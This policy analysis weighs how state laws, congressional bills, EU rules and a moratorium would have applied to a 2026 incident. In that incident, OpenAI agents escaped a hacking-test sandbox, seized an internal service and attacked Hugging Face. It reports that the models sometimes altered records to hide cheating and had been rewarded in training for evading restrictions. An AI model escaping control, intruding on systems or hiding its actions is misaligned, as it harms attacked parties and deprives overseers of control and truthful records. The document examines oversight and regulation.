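*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define four kinds of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, at least bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

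California's AI law excludes tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in saying that the law expressly excludes that kind of test. The evidence of deception has also grown since Arnold and Llerena wrote in July. OpenAI's August report says the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to hide that they had cheated. The last condition is still the hardest to meet, because an intrusion that injured nobody would have to show a greater risk of a disaster large enough for the law to call it catastrophic.

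Large developers must also send California summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A company that never assessed a prototype would have nothing to summarize. OpenAI once fought the law but has since asked California to strengthen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A stricter law would also bind competitors that have disclosed less.

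### A better-funded CAISSI

A larger budget alone would not have given the center access to the model that did most of the damage. Its agreement with OpenAI covers testing before and after public release, and OpenAI had no plans to release the prototype. The center did test the GPT-5.6 model before its launch, but much of the failure lay in OpenAI's test environment and monitoring, which the center had no right to inspect. With a larger staff, the center might have persuaded OpenAI to share its prototypes too, but that is a guess, since the relationship is voluntary.

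H.R. 9363, the bill that would write the center into law, would keep cooperation voluntary, so OpenAI could have chosen whether and when to tell the center. The center could not have ordered a halt. KQED reports that a spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but does not say whether the center was among them.

A standards body such as NIST would have been most useful after the incident. OpenAI says its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the same hacking test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The company has an obvious interest in that figure, and a public laboratory could check it by repeating the test in a more secure environment. NIST could also turn the findings into guidance for other developers. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal that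 WLRN describes, would have NIST develop ways to discover and control AI agents.

However, H.R. 9363's confidentiality clause would bar agencies from regulating OpenAI on the basis of records it gave the center.

### A regulator with the FRONTIER Act's powers

The FRONTIER Act would have required a report if the models exceeded the bill's computing threshold, which is likely for OpenAI's most capable systems. In the U.S. House text, the definition of a critical safety incident includes "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if no one is harmed.

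A developer has 72 hours to report an incident after it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If that happened on July 20, the report would have been due on July 23, two days after OpenAI told the public. The deadline would have been July 27 under Representative Nathaniel Moran's incident reporting bill and, if the incident had qualified, August 4 under California's law.

A mandatory report would therefore have warned the government earlier only if one of the earlier events counted as a "loss of control," which the bill does not define. An official could argue that OpenAI lost control by July 5, when it found that agents had taken over an internal service. The report would then have been due on July 8, the day the agents reached the internet, and the government could have asked why the hacking tests had just resumed. OpenAI could reply that its incident leaders did not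 yet understand what the agents were doing. Both readings are inferences, and defining the term would matter more than shortening the deadline.

#### What could outsiders have seen beforehand?

The bill's text covers internal testing in ways that the state laws do not. OpenAI would almost certainly count as a very large developer, so a licensed auditor, or IVO, would have examined the risks of its internal models and could have asked for its records. It is much less certain that the auditor would have spotted the danger, because OpenAI's own staff saw several of the signs and misjudged them, and an IVO might report only twice a year.

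#### Would an emergency order have helped?

The commerce secretary could have suspended "internal use" of the prototype after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill lists both cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade control as dangers. The secretary would still have had to argue that the next attack could foreseeably cause a far larger disaster than this one.

An emergency order would have come late in any case. OpenAI had already stopped the hacking test by the time it identified its agents as the likely attackers. It shut down most work with the prototype's family of models by July 23 and stopped the prototype's training on July 25, so an order on July 20 would have stopped this work at most five days sooner. The order would have made more difference to the restart. OpenAI decided for itself when its research could resume, whereas an emergency order has to state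 the conditions for lifting it.

The regulator could have learned a lot afterward, since an annual audit would check whether OpenAI followed its own incident response procedure. The public might have learned less, because incident reports would be confidential and the under secretary's yearly report to Congress would contain only anonymized, aggregate information. OpenAI's voluntary account was far more detailed, but it took five weeks to arrive. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the brief update OpenAI had given by then with Hugging Face's 23-page report.

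### EU-style multinational rules

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission gained its enforcement powers about three weeks after the intrusion. If it had already had those powers, the Commission could have demanded documents about OpenAI's models, but it would have needed some reason to ask about a prototype that no customer had used.

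The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. Counting from July 20, the report was due by July 25. As with other testing accidents, the Commission would have a stronger case over a model already on sale. GPT-5.6 was on sale during the attack. The prototype, which OpenAI says drove most of the intrusion, never went on sale, so the legal case over it would be weaker even though it was the more dangerous model.

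The Commission might have kept GPT-5.6 off the European market, but it probably could not have stopped a test inside an American laboratory. A treaty that gave inspectors access to laboratories could do more, but no such treaty exists.

The main advantage of shared rules would be the information governments got after an incident. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act would let the Commission share confidential material with the United States under an agreement. But in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI basic questions.

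The case is not a strong test of this option because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American. If the agents had broken into a French hospital, a US law might have required a report to Washington but left French officials dependent on American goodwill.

### A moratorium already in force

A pause could have prevented the incident, but only if it had begun before OpenAI trained the two models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Both models probably exceeded that level, so neither could lawfully have existed under such a pause.

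A pause that began on July 1 might have changed little. By then OpenAI had trained both models, and it is unclear whether a ban on developing advanced AI would cover tests of a finished model. OpenAI traced the behavior partly to training, where some agents had earned rewards for getting around restrictions, which made them more likely to do it again. A pause on training from the start of May would probably have interrupted that process.

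Inspectors would have had trouble finding the prototype, because OpenAI used it only internally. If the company had trained it in secret, reporting the attack would have meant confessing to a crime. Congress could reduce the incentive to stay silent by promising lighter penalties to companies that report promptly.

The permanent ban might also have applied. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the ability to enter secured systems without authorization among the bill's criteria for superintelligence. GPT-5.6 took part in such an intrusion, so under a broad reading the ban could cover a product already in use. Under a narrower reading, a system would need other abilities as well to be banned.

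If the pause had worked, it would have spared Hugging Face this accident, but nobody would have learned from it. Developers could still have studied older models, but those might not have revealed the same danger. OpenAI later chose a limited version of this option. Fortune (2026) reports that it paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls.

### The options side by side

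The table combines the results of this case with the costs and timetables of the current proposals. The $94 million figure is an estimate for a 200-person agency with pay similar to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's. The ratings for independence and reversal are judgments.

| | Better-funded CAISSI | FRONTIER Act regulator | EU-style multinational rules | Moratorium (Sanders-Casar bill) |
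|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | None over developers | Reports, audits, fines and emergency orders | Document demands, evaluations, fines and market withdrawal | Ban on covered development, with prison terms |
| Technical knowledge | Experienced testers, but few of them | Mostly in private auditors; the office starts without staff | 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit in July 2026 | None until a new department hires experts |
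| Time to first effect | Months after Congress provides money | Emergency orders at once; incident reports in about 6 months; IVOs in about 18 | In force for sales in Europe; probably years for a new treaty | At once for the pause; probably 7 to 19 months or more for the department's first rules |
| Yearly cost | $20 million to $100 million | About $94 million, though the bill authorizes nothing | Little for the US while the EU enforces; unknown for a treaty | A cabinet department's budget, plus the benefits lost to delay |
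| Independence | Weak: officials above it can stop its reports | Weak: the commerce secretary decides, though courts can review final orders | Strong from the White House, but open to trade pressure | Weak: the president can dismiss the department's head |
| Reach abroad | Can test published foreign models | Developers that operate in US commerce | Any developer that sells in a member country | Mainly US developers unless other countries join |
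| Ease of reversal | Easy now; harder with a statute | Repeal takes a law, but a secretary can decline to act | Hard for the US to change EU law; easier to leave a treaty | Ends when the department is ready; the permanent ban needs repeal |

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and the moratorium could both take effect before the responsible office had hired anyone. In July, the commerce secretary might have had the power to stop OpenAI's research but nobody to judge when it could safely restart. CAISSI would have people to make that judgment but no power to stop the research.

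### What could pass the new Congress?

None of these options was close to becoming law in early December. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 and the rest of its share of an AI package in the summer, but Saxena reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act, written by Republican Jay Obernolte, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill in December.

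The bill has 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring, but Democrat Lori Trahan and her coauthor, Obernolte, have not agreed on a final version. Trahan's revisions would expand incident reporting and require audits of "recursive self-improvement," in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

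#### Democratic majorities and a Republican president

From January 3, Democrats will control which bills get hearings and votes. Frank Pallone is in line to lead House Energy and Commerce, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). Zoe Lofgren, who is poised to lead the House Science Committee, named AI as one of her priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*. The Rio Times expects Maria Cantwell, who wants AI audited before release, to chair the Senate Commerce Committee (*US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape*, 2026).

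Most bills will still need a few Republican votes in the Senate and then President Trump's signature. He has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax," and Democrats cannot override a veto on their own.

More money for CAISSI has the best chance. H.R. 9363 has support from both parties, and Congress could increase the center's budget in a spending bill that the president would be reluctant to veto. Lofgren also wants to write stricter instructions into spending laws because the administration has withheld money from science agencies and could do the same to CAISSI.

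A narrower version of the FRONTIER Act is possible but much less likely. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill, and a future defense bill could include incident reporting in the same way. Democrats may hesitate to support the emergency powers, which would let Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suspend AI models. Speaker-designate Hakeem Jeffries has promised to investigate what he calls "corrupt abuse of power" by Lutnick and his department, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

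A binding treaty has almost no chance while Trump rejects international control of AI, and a moratorium would probably fail even without a veto. But Democrats can investigate without his signature. The committee members who could only request a briefing from OpenAI in July will soon be able to subpoena its records, which might reveal more about the Hugging Face attack than any of the state laws required the company to disclose.

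#### Which committee is in charge?

Obernolte and Trahan split their original AI package into 11 bills partly because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The FRONTIER Act went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Each committee can delay a bill or demand changes, and none has to make the bills consistent with one another.

A special committee on AI could help. Jeffries declined to rule one out in October, but some incoming chairs have lobbied against it to protect their own authority, according to Lau and colleagues. Chris Van Hollen favored a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the December 1 vote for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess incidents quickly and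 advise Congress but cannot issue subpoenas or approve bills.

#### What do voters want?

In a November exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so we can't tell how many of these voters fear powerful AI and how many object to a nearby data center. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures that restrict data centers, which suggests that local concerns were a large part of the result.

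In April 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults. It estimated that 51 percent of the public supported a pause on some AI research and 25 percent opposed it. It also estimated that 70 percent wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent favored keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

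Both surveys came before the events of 2026, and neither gave respondents the cost of a pause or an agency. They suggest that a regulator is more popular than a moratorium, but they give little guidance on the choices that divide Congress, such as whether a secretary or a judge should be able to stop a model.
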